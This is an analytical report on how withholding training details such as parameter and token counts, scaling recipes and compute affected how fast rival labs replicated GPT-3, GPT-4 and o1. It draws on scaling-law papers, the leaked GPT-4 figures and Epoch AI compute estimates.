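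For smaller groups, the main obstacle was the cost of compute, which Cottier estimated at 87 per cent (range 64 to 98) of combined spending on compute and salaries in a typical project of this kind. The second was expertise, which could partly replace money. He thought that one of the best three to seven labs could replicate GPT-3 for about $2 million of compute, because its engineers would waste little and its chips would cost less. Four people with two years of relevant experience between them would need about $10 million, to allow for mistakes. The $8 million difference is a very rough estimate of the value of know-how and cheaper chips, and is about 18 times his estimate for the published settings.

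### Hiding the numbers while showing the results

These findings cast doubt on OpenAI's approach to GPT-4, which was to withhold the figures but publish the test scores and show that scaling had been predictable. If GPT-4 spread in the same way as GPT-3, the withheld figures would save a follower a few weeks, while the published results could save a strong rival six months. Hiding the figures would also do little to slow small groups, since they lacked chips. It would mainly slow the middling developers in Shevlane and Dafoe's "Goldilocks zone".

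The history of GPT-3 also suggests that a product spreads the idea better than a paper does. Kaplan and colleagues' scaling laws had been public for four months when GPT-3 appeared. OpenAI wrote the GPT-3 paper plainly to avoid hype. Google searches for GPT-3 stayed at 1 or 2 per cent of their eventual peak for six weeks, then rose sharply in mid-July, when people with early access posted examples on Twitter of the model writing working code. Cottier couldn't tell whether DeepMind and Google had reacted to the paper, the excitement or inside knowledge, but he concluded that developers should think as carefully about drawing attention to a result as about publishing it.

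By the time GPT-4 was released, GPT-3 had already convinced Google and DeepMind that scaling worked. GPT-4 may still have convinced investors and governments elsewhere. Once everyone believes in scaling, a lab has little left to hide except the details of how to do it.

GPT-3's figures may also have been worth unusually little because they were not very good. Cottier used the loss formula of Hoffmann and colleagues to look for a cheaper way to reach the same predicted loss. In that formula, GPT-3's 175 billion parameters leave a penalty of 0.06, but its 300 billion tokens leave a penalty of 0.25. A model with 15 billion parameters and 1.17 trillion tokens has penalties of 0.14 and 0.17, which add up to the same 0.31. It needs far less compute:

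6 × 15 billion × 1.17 trillion ≈ 1.05 × 10²³ FLOP

That is a third of the compute GPT-3 used. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted their recipe in three ways, and the version used here favours more text, so its ratio of tokens to parameters is much higher than Chinchilla's 20. A better recipe could therefore save a follower two-thirds of the compute for the final run, while GPT-3's own settings saved about 8 per cent of the total. If a lab had privately found a recipe this good, publishing N and D would reveal much of it, because the ratio between them is the main part of the recipe. For this reason, the 8 per cent figure can't simply be applied to GPT-4.

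Cottier favoured more secrecy, especially about insights of this kind. He wanted the leading labs to discuss the risks of publishing them in private, and guessed that such talks had a 20 per cent chance of preventing one publication a year as important as Hoffmann and colleagues' recipe. His low estimate for published hyperparameters is more credible because he had no wish to play down the effects of publishing.

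### Delayed papers

A lab can also hold back the whole result for a while. Cottier's best guess is that OpenAI finished training GPT-3 in October 2019, seven months before it published the paper, and could have been ready to publish four months sooner than it did. A senior member of OpenAI told the researcher Toby Shevlane that the company had delayed the paper partly out of concern about artificial general intelligence, but added that "it's months, it doesn't really count". The same person described the wait as nerve-racking, because OpenAI stood to lose a lot if another lab published first.

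OpenAI held back the news that GPT-3 existed, but it included the figures in the paper when it published. That delay is still the closest case in the record to a lab taking a commercial risk to keep its figures secret.

DeepMind waited longer. It finished Gopher in December 2020 and published the paper a year later, about nine months after it could have. Irving told Cottier that DeepMind had withheld Gopher's weights, code and data to reduce the spread of things that could cause harm without further work on alignment, meaning work to make a model behave as its developers intend. Cottier guessed that DeepMind had delayed the paper for the same reason. Similarly, Turc thought ethical concerns were Google's most important reason for not releasing language models. But Irving and Turc were talking mainly about releasing models, and DeepMind eventually published Gopher's size and number of training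 tokens, and Google published PaLM's size.

Cottier thought that the delays in publishing GPT-3 and Gopher had both probably slowed diffusion significantly, though he did not estimate by how much. The case is stronger for GPT-3. If news of GPT-3 prompted DeepMind and Google to act, then keeping it quiet for four more months probably held them back by some part of that time. By the time Gopher was ready, GPT-3 was already public. Between March and December 2021, when DeepMind could have published Gopher but didn't, Naver in South Korea, AI21 Labs, Inspur and Baidu in China, and a partnership of Microsoft and Nvidia all appear to have finished models of roughly GPT-3's class. They evidently did not need the Gopher paper, though it might have saved them some effort.

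This kind of delay hides the idea as well as the details, so it should work better than publishing a result without the numbers. It is also harder for a company to sustain, because it can't sell a model while hiding that the model exists.

### How far to trust the estimates

Cottier made all the estimates himself, in his first large project on AI governance. About 14 outside professionals commented on his summaries and a colleague checked some of the reasoning, but nobody made independent estimates to compare with his. He acknowledged that many of his main conclusions rested more on argument and intuition than on hard evidence, and that his ranges often spanned a factor of ten. He also warned on the cover sheet of his database that it was incomplete and that its sources weren't always the most reliable available.

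A more serious limitation is that in all nine cases the developer published the architecture and hyperparameters, so Cottier never saw anyone try to copy a model whose settings were secret. His figure for what publication saved is therefore a guess about a situation that first arose with GPT-4 in March 2023, a few months after he finished.

He also studied only publicly known models, and did not investigate leaks or espionage because he had found no sign that they had mattered. His count of replications leaves out Anthropic, whose founders had led the work on GPT-3. One reader of the study guessed that Anthropic had privately matched GPT-3 by the middle of 2021. If that is right, the fastest true replication took about a year and was done by people who already knew how to build GPT-3.

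The large differences in the study are more reliable than the individual figures. Cottier's estimates would have to be wrong by a factor of about twenty for GPT-3's published settings to have saved a replicator as much money as newer chips did. A much smaller error would reverse the order of the two-week and four-week estimates.

### The forecasts, four years on

In late 2022 Cottier was 70 per cent confident that the three leading developers would become more closed on average. He expected this to hold in every year from 2023 until AI transformed society as much as the industrial revolution did. It has held so far. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which has since joined the leaders, all withhold the sizes of their best models. Cottier also predicted, with 65 per cent confidence, that Google would release fewer of its best models, and he was right.

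The change went further than he seems to have expected. He had described a strong incentive for leading labs to keep publishing hyperparameters, because researchers like to work where others can see and reproduce their work. Within months OpenAI had stopped publishing them, and it continued to attract researchers. He had listed four pressures towards secrecy: keeping a lead, protecting intellectual property, avoiding regulators' attention, and limiting both harm from misuse and the bad publicity it would bring. Safety was only part of the last of these.

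He also predicted that closed labs would keep provoking others into releasing open models, as EleutherAI, Meta and BigScience had done, for at least five years. This looked right in October 2026, with more than a year left. Companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba have taken over most of the role that volunteers and public funding played in 2022, and OpenAI itself released open-weight models in 2025 after DeepSeek's success. Cottier thought it more likely than not that this reaction to closed labs would weaken after five years, either because the leaders would be too far ahead for anyone to copy or because even the open developers would consider their best models too dangerous to release.

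## Experiments that rediscovered the scaling recipes in public

A developer that doesn't know its rivals' parameter and token counts can find good values by training a few hundred small models. Two teams published such experiments before OpenAI stopped disclosing these counts, and their recipes differed widely. The field took about two years to discover that the first recipe was wrong and another two to explain why, although finding the explanation took very little compute.

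### Two recipes from similar experiments

In January 2020 Kaplan and colleagues trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on web pages that Reddit users had linked to. Most runs followed the same schedule of 250,000 steps, with about half a million tokens in each, or 131 billion tokens in total. The researchers looked for the model size that did best at each compute budget. After a correction for the number of tokens per step, they concluded that

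N ∝ C^0.73 and D ∝ C^0.27

A lab with ten times the compute should therefore build a model about 5.5 times as large but train it on only 1.8 times as much text.

Two years later Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models, of 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and estimated the best split of compute between model size and data in three ways. First they trained each size of model for four different lengths of time and noted which run had the lowest loss at each level of compute. Then they fixed nine compute budgets, from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, and trained models of many sizes on each. At a fixed budget, a model that is too large is trained on too little text, and one that is too small can't make full use of its training text, so the best size is the one in between where loss is lowest. Finally, they fitted their loss formula to all the runs.

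The three methods found that the best number of parameters, N, grows as compute raised to the power of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46. With an exponent of 0.50, a developer with ten times the compute should train a model with about 3.2 times the parameters on about 3.2 times the text.

For Gopher's compute budget, this meant a model of 40 to 70 billion parameters instead of 280 billion. Chinchilla, at the top of that range, scored 67.6 per cent on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, while Gopher scored 60.0. Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledged that these were the only two comparable runs at that scale. The result is good evidence that a smaller model trained for longer does better, but much weaker evidence for any exact ratio of training data to parameters.

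### Why the recipes disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the gap between the two recipes to the learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the parameters. Developers usually lower it during a run, and a model does best if the rate reaches its minimum just as training ends. Kaplan and colleagues had used one long schedule for every model, so the losses they recorded early in a run were worse than a properly planned short run would have achieved. This made training on less text look worse than it was. The explanation was plausible, but nobody had shown that it accounted for the gap.

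In June 2024, a team of academics in Israel, the United States and Germany (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues) tested it in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*. They reproduced the Kaplan result and then changed one part of the set-up at a time. The table gives their exponents for N on RefinedWeb, a public collection of web text.

| Set-up | Exponent for N |
|---|---|
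| Kaplan's set-up, reproduced | 0.835 |
| Final layer included in the compute | 0.706 |
| Shorter warm-up as well | 0.602 |
| Learning rate lowered over each run as well | 0.571 |
| Settings tuned for each model size, constant learning rate | 0.497 |

The reproduction starts above 0.73 because Kaplan and colleagues' figure was 0.88 before they corrected it. They had left out the arithmetic in the model's final layer, which turns its internal numbers into a prediction. That hardly matters in a large model, but the final layer accounted for about 90 per cent of the arithmetic in the smallest models Porian and colleagues trained. The warm-up, when the learning rate rises from zero at the start of training, lasted 1.57 billion tokens for every model size. For small models, the best point to stop training came before the warm-up ended. Small models also had too few training steps, because each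 step used half a million tokens.

Changing the learning-rate schedule, the first suspected cause, moved the exponent only from 0.60 to 0.57. The last set-up matched the Chinchilla recipe without lowering the learning rate during training.

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, reached a similar answer in the same month by a different method. They started from the Chinchilla loss formula and calculated the exponent that someone would find by studying only models as small as Kaplan's and leaving out the embedding parameters, which convert tokens into numbers. The exponent rose to between 0.74 and 0.78. They then trained five tiny models, the largest with 4.6 million parameters, and got 0.49 when they counted every parameter and 0.74 when they left out the embedding parameters. By the 6ND formula, those five runs took about 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, a ten-millionth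 of GPT-3's compute. Pearce and Song did not find the warm-up problem, which explains why their results were close to the corrected figure of 0.73 and not the raw 0.88.

Porian and colleagues reported using 1.54 × 10²⁰ FLOP for their last series of runs and another 2.04 × 10²⁰ to search for good settings. The total is about 1/1,600 of Gopher's training compute. One Nvidia H100, a standard chip of the time, could do that much computation in about ten days at 40 per cent of its top speed, for around $500 at a rent of $2 an hour. Small models use such chips less efficiently, so the true cost would be higher, but a university could still easily afford it.

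These experiments make the recipe look easier to rediscover than it was. Porian and colleagues knew which answer they were looking for, and Pearce and Song built their analysis on Chinchilla's published formula. In 2021, a developer that knew only the Kaplan recipe had little reason to suspect the warm-up. According to Porian and colleagues, that recipe influenced the size of GPT-3 and several later models, and nobody published a better one for 26 months. If DeepMind had not published Chinchilla, some of its rivals might have kept building oversized models for much longer. But the correction was already public when the frontier labs stopped publishing such details.

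### What the better recipe was worth

The loss formula allows a rough estimate of what rivals would have lost. With the values that Hoffmann and colleagues printed, it is

L(N, D) = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

For Gopher, with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, this gives

1.69 + 0.052 + 0.251 = 1.993

Most of the avoidable loss comes from the shortage of text. A model with 35 billion parameters and 700 billion tokens, which keeps to Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, reaches almost the same loss:

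1.69 + 0.106 + 0.198 = 1.994

By 6ND, Gopher takes 5.04 × 10²³ FLOP and the smaller model 1.47 × 10²³, which is 3.4 times less.

However, the printed formula was wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found the error without access to DeepMind's data. They extracted the position and colour of each point in one of the DeepMind paper's graphs to recover the size, compute and loss of about 240 runs. The printed formula fitted these runs badly. It implied that about 70 tokens per parameter was best, although DeepMind had trained Chinchilla on 20. Its uncertainty ranges were also so narrow that DeepMind would have needed some 600,000 runs to justify them.

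There were two causes. DeepMind had rounded the last exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28, which overstates the penalty for too little text by about 13 per cent at 100 billion tokens. (The more precise value survived in comments in the paper's source files.) The fitting program had also stopped too early, as the DeepMind researchers later confirmed. Besiroglu and colleagues' own fit is

L(N, D) = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

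This formula gives Gopher a loss of 2.000 and the 35-billion-parameter model a slightly higher 2.018. Matching Gopher takes about 47 billion parameters and 890 billion tokens, or 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP, so the compute saving is a factor of 2.0, not 3.4. The same correction reduces the saving Cottier calculated for GPT-3 from two-thirds of the compute to about two-fifths.

The compute saved is still about 700 times what Porian and colleagues used for their last series of runs and the search for settings. A company about to train a model of Gopher's size would be foolish to skip such experiments, whatever its rivals published.

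Besiroglu and colleagues could correct the formula only because DeepMind had published a graph with real numbers on its axes. Nobody could make a similar correction from OpenAI's graphs for GPT-4. The recipe has held up better than the formula. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that the main results hold despite sizeable changes to the underlying data.

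*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the recipe's 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss only for a fixed training budget. A company that expects many customers also has to pay for every answer the model writes, and a smaller model costs less to run. Developers therefore train many models on far more text than the recipe calls for. A rival who saw a frontier lab's parameter and token counts today might learn as much about the traffic the lab expects as about the science of scaling.

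### Scaling studies published after GPT-4

Ten months after the GPT-4 report, DeepSeek published *DeepSeek LLM* (2024), which contains much of the kinds of detail OpenAI had left out. DeepSeek's researchers trained small models with many combinations of learning rate and batch size (the number of tokens per step) and fitted formulas that give good values of both for any compute budget. They then repeated Hoffmann and colleagues' valley method with eight budgets, from 10¹⁷ to 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

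The best split of compute between model size and data depended on the text. The exponent for model size was 0.45 on an early version of DeepSeek's own data, 0.52 on a later version and 0.58 on the public collection OpenWebText2. DeepSeek attributed the differences to the quality of the text, arguing that better text favours larger models. Porian and colleagues got 0.52 on OpenWebText2 and suspected that DeepSeek had trained on some of it more than once. But they had borrowed DeepSeek's approach to tuning, and their formula for batch size closely matched DeepSeek's. Each group could check and use the other's work because both had published it.

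Meta used the same method at a much larger scale. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes training models of up to 16 billion parameters on compute budgets from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 10²² FLOP. Meta extrapolated the trend to the 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP it planned to use, which predicted an optimum of 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens. The finished model has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. The paper shows how Meta made the kind of decision OpenAI had concealed, at about 120 times GPT-3's compute. The predicted optimum was about 41 tokens per parameter, twice Chinchilla's ratio of 20, so copying Chinchilla would have misled Meta somewhat.

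The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives similar detail about a different kind of model, a mixture-of-experts, which sends each token through only some of its parameters, in this case 37 billion out of 671 billion. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, which by 6ND comes to 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a tenth of the figure for the largest Llama 3. The report also describes how DeepSeek spread work across its chips and did much of the arithmetic at lower numerical precision. It puts the training at 2.788 million chip-hours, or about $5.6 million at $2 per chip-hour. That total excludes DeepSeek's earlier research and experiments, some of which a lab that reads the report can avoid repeating.

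Some companies have published experiments that used as much compute as training a released model. In *Predictable Scale* (2025), Li, Zheng and colleagues at StepFun, another Chinese developer, trained 3,700 models to find how the best learning rate and batch size depend on N and D, using nearly a million chip-hours. Their follow-up, *Farseer* (2025), mapped how loss depends on N and D, using about three million chip-hours, slightly more than DeepSeek reported for V3. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) describes Farseer as the largest open set of runs made with a single recipe at modern scale.

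Other researchers can reuse such results almost for free. *Practical Scaling Laws* tested a new loss formula on Farseer and four other published sets. It used Porian and colleagues' runs in place of Kaplan and colleagues' raw data, which were never released. *Skaling* (2026) tried another formula on several of the public sets. With only part of the Farseer data, that formula's error on the most distant predictions was about a sixth of the Chinchilla formula's. With the full data, the two formulas did about equally well on those predictions.

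Mixture-of-experts models need their own recipes, since a developer must also choose how many parameters to use on each token. Tian, Chen and colleagues at Ant Group trained more than 300 such models for *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025). They used the results to design a model that uses 0.85 billion parameters per token. It matched an ordinary model with 6.1 billion parameters, using less than a seventh of the compute.

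Small companies now build large models from these public parts. The American company Arcee trained a mixture-of-experts model with 400 billion parameters, 13 billion of them active on each token, in 33 days. Arcee's paper *Trinity Large* says the company was comfortable with its batch size partly because of a paper by MiniMax, a Chinese competitor. By the 6ND approximation, the run took about 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, four times GPT-3's compute.

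### Forecasts announced in advance

OpenAI claimed to have predicted GPT-4's loss before the training run finished, but outsiders could not check this. The American project Marin, which works entirely in public, has since made forecasts that they can check. Marin's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens* documents one of the models in Delphi, a set that Marin trained in 2026 with a single recipe. Marin used 81 runs of between 3 × 10¹⁸ and 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP to forecast the loss of a run of 10²³ FLOP, with 25 billion parameters and about 600 billion tokens. It published the forecast before training the larger model, and the forecast was within 0.2 per cent of the actual loss.

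*Meta Models* (2026) compared several methods on the seven largest Delphi runs. A Chinchilla formula fitted to the small runs missed the true losses by 0.149 on average, while Marin's forecast missed by 0.018 and the method in *Meta Models* by 0.009. The *Meta Models* method had the advantage of being designed after the results were known. Marin also forecast a loss of 2.252 for a mixture-of-experts run with the same compute, 1e23 FLOPs. The finished model reached a lower loss than forecast, according to Backlist's *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (2026).

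Public forecasting has not caught up with what OpenAI reported in 2023. Marin forecast its largest Delphi run from runs that used at most 1/333 of its compute, while OpenAI predicted GPT-4's loss from models that used at most 1/10,000 of its compute. Marin's target was also a third of the size of GPT-3's training run. But outsiders can now copy Marin's procedure, which they cannot do with the one OpenAI used for GPT-4.

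### OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1

All of these studies concern pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text. In September 2024 OpenAI demonstrated a second way to use compute. It had trained a model called o1 by reinforcement learning, which means letting the model attempt problems and adjusting its parameters to make successful attempts more likely. The model wrote out a long chain of thought before answering.

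OpenAI's *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024), like the GPT-4 report, published results but withheld important details of how they were achieved. One graph showed o1's score on the AIME, a difficult school mathematics competition, rising steadily with the compute used for reinforcement learning. Another showed it rising with the compute used in answering each question. Neither compute axis had any numbers. OpenAI also withheld the training algorithm and the size of the model. It published a few complete chains of thought as examples but hid the rest from users, citing competitive advantage as one reason.

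DeepSeek released a preview of a similar model ten weeks later. In January 2025, about four months after o1, it published *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) together with the weights. The method was surprisingly simple. DeepSeek took its V3 model and gave it problems in mathematics and programming whose answers a computer could check. For each problem the model wrote a group of answers, and each answer received a reward r, mainly for being correct. The training software then compared it with the rest of the group:

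advantage = (r − group average) / group standard deviation

Training made answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. In the first version, R1-Zero, this raised the AIME score from 15.6 to 71.0 per cent, and the chains of thought grew longer although nobody had asked for longer ones. The final R1 scored 79.8 per cent, against 79.2 for o1. In a later version of the paper, DeepSeek reported that this took about 147,000 chip-hours, or $294,000, on top of V3, which is a twentieth of what it took to train V3.

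The o1 demonstration probably helped other labs a good deal. They learned from it that reinforcement learning on long chains of thought worked and kept improving with more compute, and the examples showed what successful reasoning looked like. DeepSeek credited o1 with being first to use longer chains of thought in this way. Moonshot AI, another Chinese lab, announced its Kimi k1.5 model, which used a broadly similar method, on the same day as R1. That timing would have been less likely if neither lab had seen o1.

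But DeepSeek had already published the group-comparison method in February 2024, seven months before o1, in a paper on mathematical problems. After R1's release, Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said that DeepSeek had independently found some of o1's core ideas. OpenAI had little to gain by conceding this, which makes the remark somewhat more credible, although the company also suspected DeepSeek of training on answers from OpenAI's models. Without o1, R1 might therefore have appeared only somewhat later.

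OpenAI slowed its followers by withholding o1's method. DeepSeek's paper describes two failed attempts, one to score each step of the reasoning separately and one to search through a tree of possible steps. Many outsiders had guessed that o1 used one or both. A proper description of o1 would have spared DeepSeek this work, but the whole gap between o1 and DeepSeek's model was only four months, and DeepSeek would have needed part of that to train and test a model even with full instructions. Withholding the method therefore probably delayed the best-prepared follower by weeks or a few months.

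The missing numbers on the axes probably mattered more for planning an expensive run than for building a first model, where a lab could keep training and watch the score. Nobody could tell from a logarithmic axis without numbers how much compute each further gain would need or how close the method was to its limit.

Public research on that question took longer. Thirteen months after o1, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) published *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, based on more than 400,000 chip-hours of experiments. They found that the share of problems a model solves, R, follows an S-shaped curve:

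R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

Here R₀ is the starting score, A the ceiling, C_mid the compute at which the model has made half of the possible gain, and B the steepness of the curve. Some changes to the training method raised the ceiling, but many others only changed how quickly the model approached it, so a method that looks best in a short run may have a low ceiling. Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first part of a run of 100,000 chip-hours, and it predicted the rest well. If OpenAI had such a curve in 2024, withholding it may have preserved a planning advantage for about a year, though nobody outside the company can say how good its version was.

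### What public experiments may still lack

The training text is harder to copy than the recipe. Meta disclosed that about half of Llama 3's training mixture was general knowledge, a quarter mathematics and reasoning, 17 per cent code and 8 per cent other languages, but it did not release the text. Arcee relied on an outside firm, DatologyAI, for its 17 trillion tokens, more than 8 trillion of which were synthetic, or written by a model. If DeepSeek is right that the best split between parameters and tokens depends on the quality of the text, a lab with private data needs its own experiments, and its results may not apply to other labs.

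Text is also becoming scarce relative to compute, so developers increasingly need to know how to train on the same text several times. *Pre-training under infinite compute* releases the logs of about 2,000 runs on this problem. The best value of weight decay, a setting that discourages a model from memorising its text, was 30 times the usual one, so developers who copied the standard settings would have used far too little.

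Engineering know-how is only partly public. During 54 days of training the largest Llama 3, Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions, about one every three hours, mostly from faulty hardware. A formula for model size and the amount of training data does not help a team recover from them. Some of the secrets that Amodei valued at $100 million may be ways to train more efficiently that public studies have not found.

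Marin provides some evidence that a small team can train a large model without the details that frontier labs withhold. The project trained a 32-billion-parameter model on about 6.4 trillion tokens, using roughly 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. According to Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025), one person kept the run going on most days. Google supplied the chips and software, so it had reason to make them sound easy to use. Still, Marin has published its own account of what went wrong, which other teams can read before they start training. It describes instability between steps 70,000 and 80,000 that forced the team to change the recipe mid-run.

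Small experiments can also give the wrong answer about large models, as Kaplan's did. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) found that formulas predict poorly when fitted to runs with too little variety in their ratio of tokens to parameters. A follower that trained only at the published ratio of 20 would save compute but learn little about what happens at 200. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026), which used data from Chinchilla and Llama 3 runs that researchers had read off published graphs, found that different formulas can fit the same runs about equally well. These formulas may give different predictions for a run thousands of times larger, and only someone who can pay for that run will find out which is right.

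Loss is also an imperfect guide to what a model can do. Porian and colleagues noted that most of the abilities people care about do not appear in models as small as theirs. A frontier lab can check its predictions against successive large models, and what it learns from those checks is probably the hardest part of its knowledge to reproduce. Apart from a few developers such as Meta and DeepSeek, those who publish scaling studies have rarely trained anything near the frontier, so they cannot tell how far their best recipe falls short of the ones that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google use.

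## Leaks, outside estimates and the measured lag of followers

A follower can learn a lab's figures without running any experiments if someone leaks them or outsiders can estimate them well enough. Figures that seem to be GPT-4's became public less than four months after its release. Labs have guarded later models better, but developers who give their models away have trailed the leaders by only a few months on most measures.

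### The GPT-4 leak

The research firm SemiAnalysis described GPT-4's design in general terms in January 2023, two months before the model's release. In June George Hotz, a well-known hacker who founded a self-driving company, said GPT-4 combined eight models of 220 billion parameters each, or 1.76 trillion in total. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4 architecture, datasets, costs and more leaked* (2023), other AI experts thought he was very likely right. One was Soumith Chintala, a founder of the programming tool PyTorch, who then worked at Meta. He wrote that he might have heard the same, and guessed that such information "is passed around but no one wants to say it out loud".

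SemiAnalysis published a fuller account on 10 July, titled *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE*. Patel and Wong (2023) said they had gathered the parameter count, the token count and much else from many sources. They put the numbers behind a paywall, but by the next day the details were on Twitter and the text-sharing site Pastebin. According to The Decoder's summary, GPT-4 had about 1.8 trillion parameters and was trained on about 13 trillion tokens for about $63 million. OpenAI has never confirmed any of these details.

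On this account GPT-4 was a mixture-of-experts model with 16 experts of about 111 billion parameters each, and each token passed through two of them. The two experts together have 222 billion parameters, so

C ≈ 6 × 222 billion × 13 trillion ≈ 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Epoch AI estimates 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. This should be somewhat higher than a figure that counts only the experts, because each token also passes through layers that all the experts share. If those layers had about 47 billion parameters, the two figures would agree, and the model would have 1.82 trillion parameters in total, close to the leaked count. Using all 1.8 trillion parameters in the formula would give 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, nearly seven times too much.

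The fit is less impressive than it looks, because the two figures may share a source. Epoch AI calculated its figure from the hardware and the length of the training run, which it knew only from secondhand reports. Klu's *Everything We Know About GPT-4*, a software vendor's summary of what was circulating, has about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips running for 90 to 100 days. An A100 can do at most 3.12 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so 95 days at full speed would give

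25,000 × 95 × 86,400 × 3.12 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP

To perform 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations, the chips would have had to run at about a third of full speed, which is normal for a large training run. If all the figures came from one leak, this shows only that they are consistent with one another. That is still some evidence that they are real, since someone inventing them would have had to know a good deal about training.

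Inflection AI, a rival lab, said its Inflection-2.5 model had used 40 per cent of GPT-4's compute. Epoch AI assumes that Inflection-2.5 took at least the 10²⁵ FLOP used for its predecessor, which would put GPT-4 at 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP or more. Inflection may have relied on the same leak, but it was confident enough of GPT-4's compute to make the comparison publicly.

The leak also revealed roughly how OpenAI had split its compute between model size and training data. The leaked figure of 13 trillion tokens works out to about 50 for each active parameter, and this ratio was the part of the recipe that OpenAI had hidden most carefully in its graphs. Open-weight developers still took time to catch up. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* identifies the largest Llama 3, which Meta released in July 2024, a year after the leak, as the first open model to replicate GPT-4's capability.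 Meta had not copied the leaked mixture-of-experts design, since Llama 3 passes every token through all of its parameters. Mistral released a mixture-of-experts model five months after the leak, but Google had published such designs years before.

This suggests that Meta was waiting for something other than GPT-4's figures, but the evidence is weak. Nobody outside OpenAI could be sure the figures were right, and a company about to spend tens of millions of dollars may not want to rely on an anonymous source.

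Patel and Wong thought OpenAI had kept GPT-4's design secret because others could replicate it, not because it posed a risk to humanity, though they were guessing at the motive. They named eight companies, including Google, Meta and Anthropic, that they expected to match GPT-4 in the near term. Their forecast assumed that engineering talent and money would matter more than the secret numbers, and events over the next year roughly matched it.

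### How outsiders estimate compute

Epoch AI keeps the best-known public database of training compute. Epoch AI's *Estimation* explains where the figures come from when a developer doesn't state them. If the parameter and token counts are public, Epoch AI uses 6ND, multiplied by the number of times the model went through the text. If only the hardware is known, it works from the chips and the running time, usually assuming that the chips reached 30 to 50 per cent of their top speed. OpenAI said, for instance, that it had trained an early image model, ImageGPT, for about 2,500 chip-days on a chip that can do 1.25 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. With an assumed 30 per cent of top speed, that gives

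2,500 × 86,400 × 1.25 × 10¹⁴ × 0.3 ≈ 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP

For many closed models neither set of facts is available, so Epoch AI estimates compute from test scores. For each test, it uses models whose compute is known to fit an S-shaped curve showing how scores rise with compute. It then finds the compute that corresponds to the closed model's score on each curve and takes the median across the tests.

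Epoch AI tested this method by estimating the compute of models for which it already had reliable figures, without using those figures. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The method put DeepSeek-V2 at 4.6 times its true compute and the largest Llama 3 model at about two-thirds of its true compute.

Such estimates assume that the closed model is about as efficient as the models on the curve. Developers find better methods every year, so a recent model can score well with less compute than the curve implies. Epoch AI doesn't use the method for reasoning models such as o1, because part of their score comes from compute used while answering. Epoch AI has also argued that GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5. If so, a better model no longer implies a bigger training run. But its central estimates, 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-5 and 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4.5, are much too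 rough to show which took more.

Companies sometimes unintentionally help outsiders estimate training compute. Anthropic said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train, and Epoch AI used that figure to estimate a range of 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP. Researchers have also inferred some information about models' sizes from their public interfaces. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), for example, describes it as plausible that OpenAI's "mini" models have several times fewer parameters than the full models.

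Epoch AI grades each compute estimate by whether it is 90 per cent confident that the true figure is within a factor of 3, 10 or 31. Its documentation gives GPT-4 as an example of the least certain grade, but its more recent tables put GPT-4 in the middle grade. GPT-5 is in the least certain grade, so its true compute could be anywhere from 2 × 10²⁴ to 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP. That range, from a tenth of GPT-4's compute to about a hundred times as much, is so wide that a rival would learn almost nothing from it.

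Most of the leading models of early 2026 have no compute estimate. Epoch AI's May 2026 table has no compute figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro or Meta's Muse Spark. Secrecy may not explain every gap, since the table also lacks figures for some open-weight models, such as GLM-5 and Kimi K2.6. However, those two models have public parameter counts, unlike GPT-5.5.

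Labs have therefore kept these figures secret much more successfully since GPT-4. GPT-4's leaked figures are also out of date. Epoch AI found that training tokens per active parameter in open-weight models had grown about threefold a year since 2022. By 2025 recent models had about 400 tokens per parameter, roughly 20 times Chinchilla's ratio, so GPT-4's leaked ratio of about 50 would be a poor guide for a developer today.

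### How far open-weight models trail

If secrecy slows followers, they should lag behind. Open-weight models are convenient for measuring the lag because anyone can test them and their release dates are public. Epoch AI compares them with closed models on its Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. In October 2025, it reported that the best open-weight models had trailed the best models overall by an average of three months since January 2023. In May 2026, it found an average lag of four months since the start of that year.

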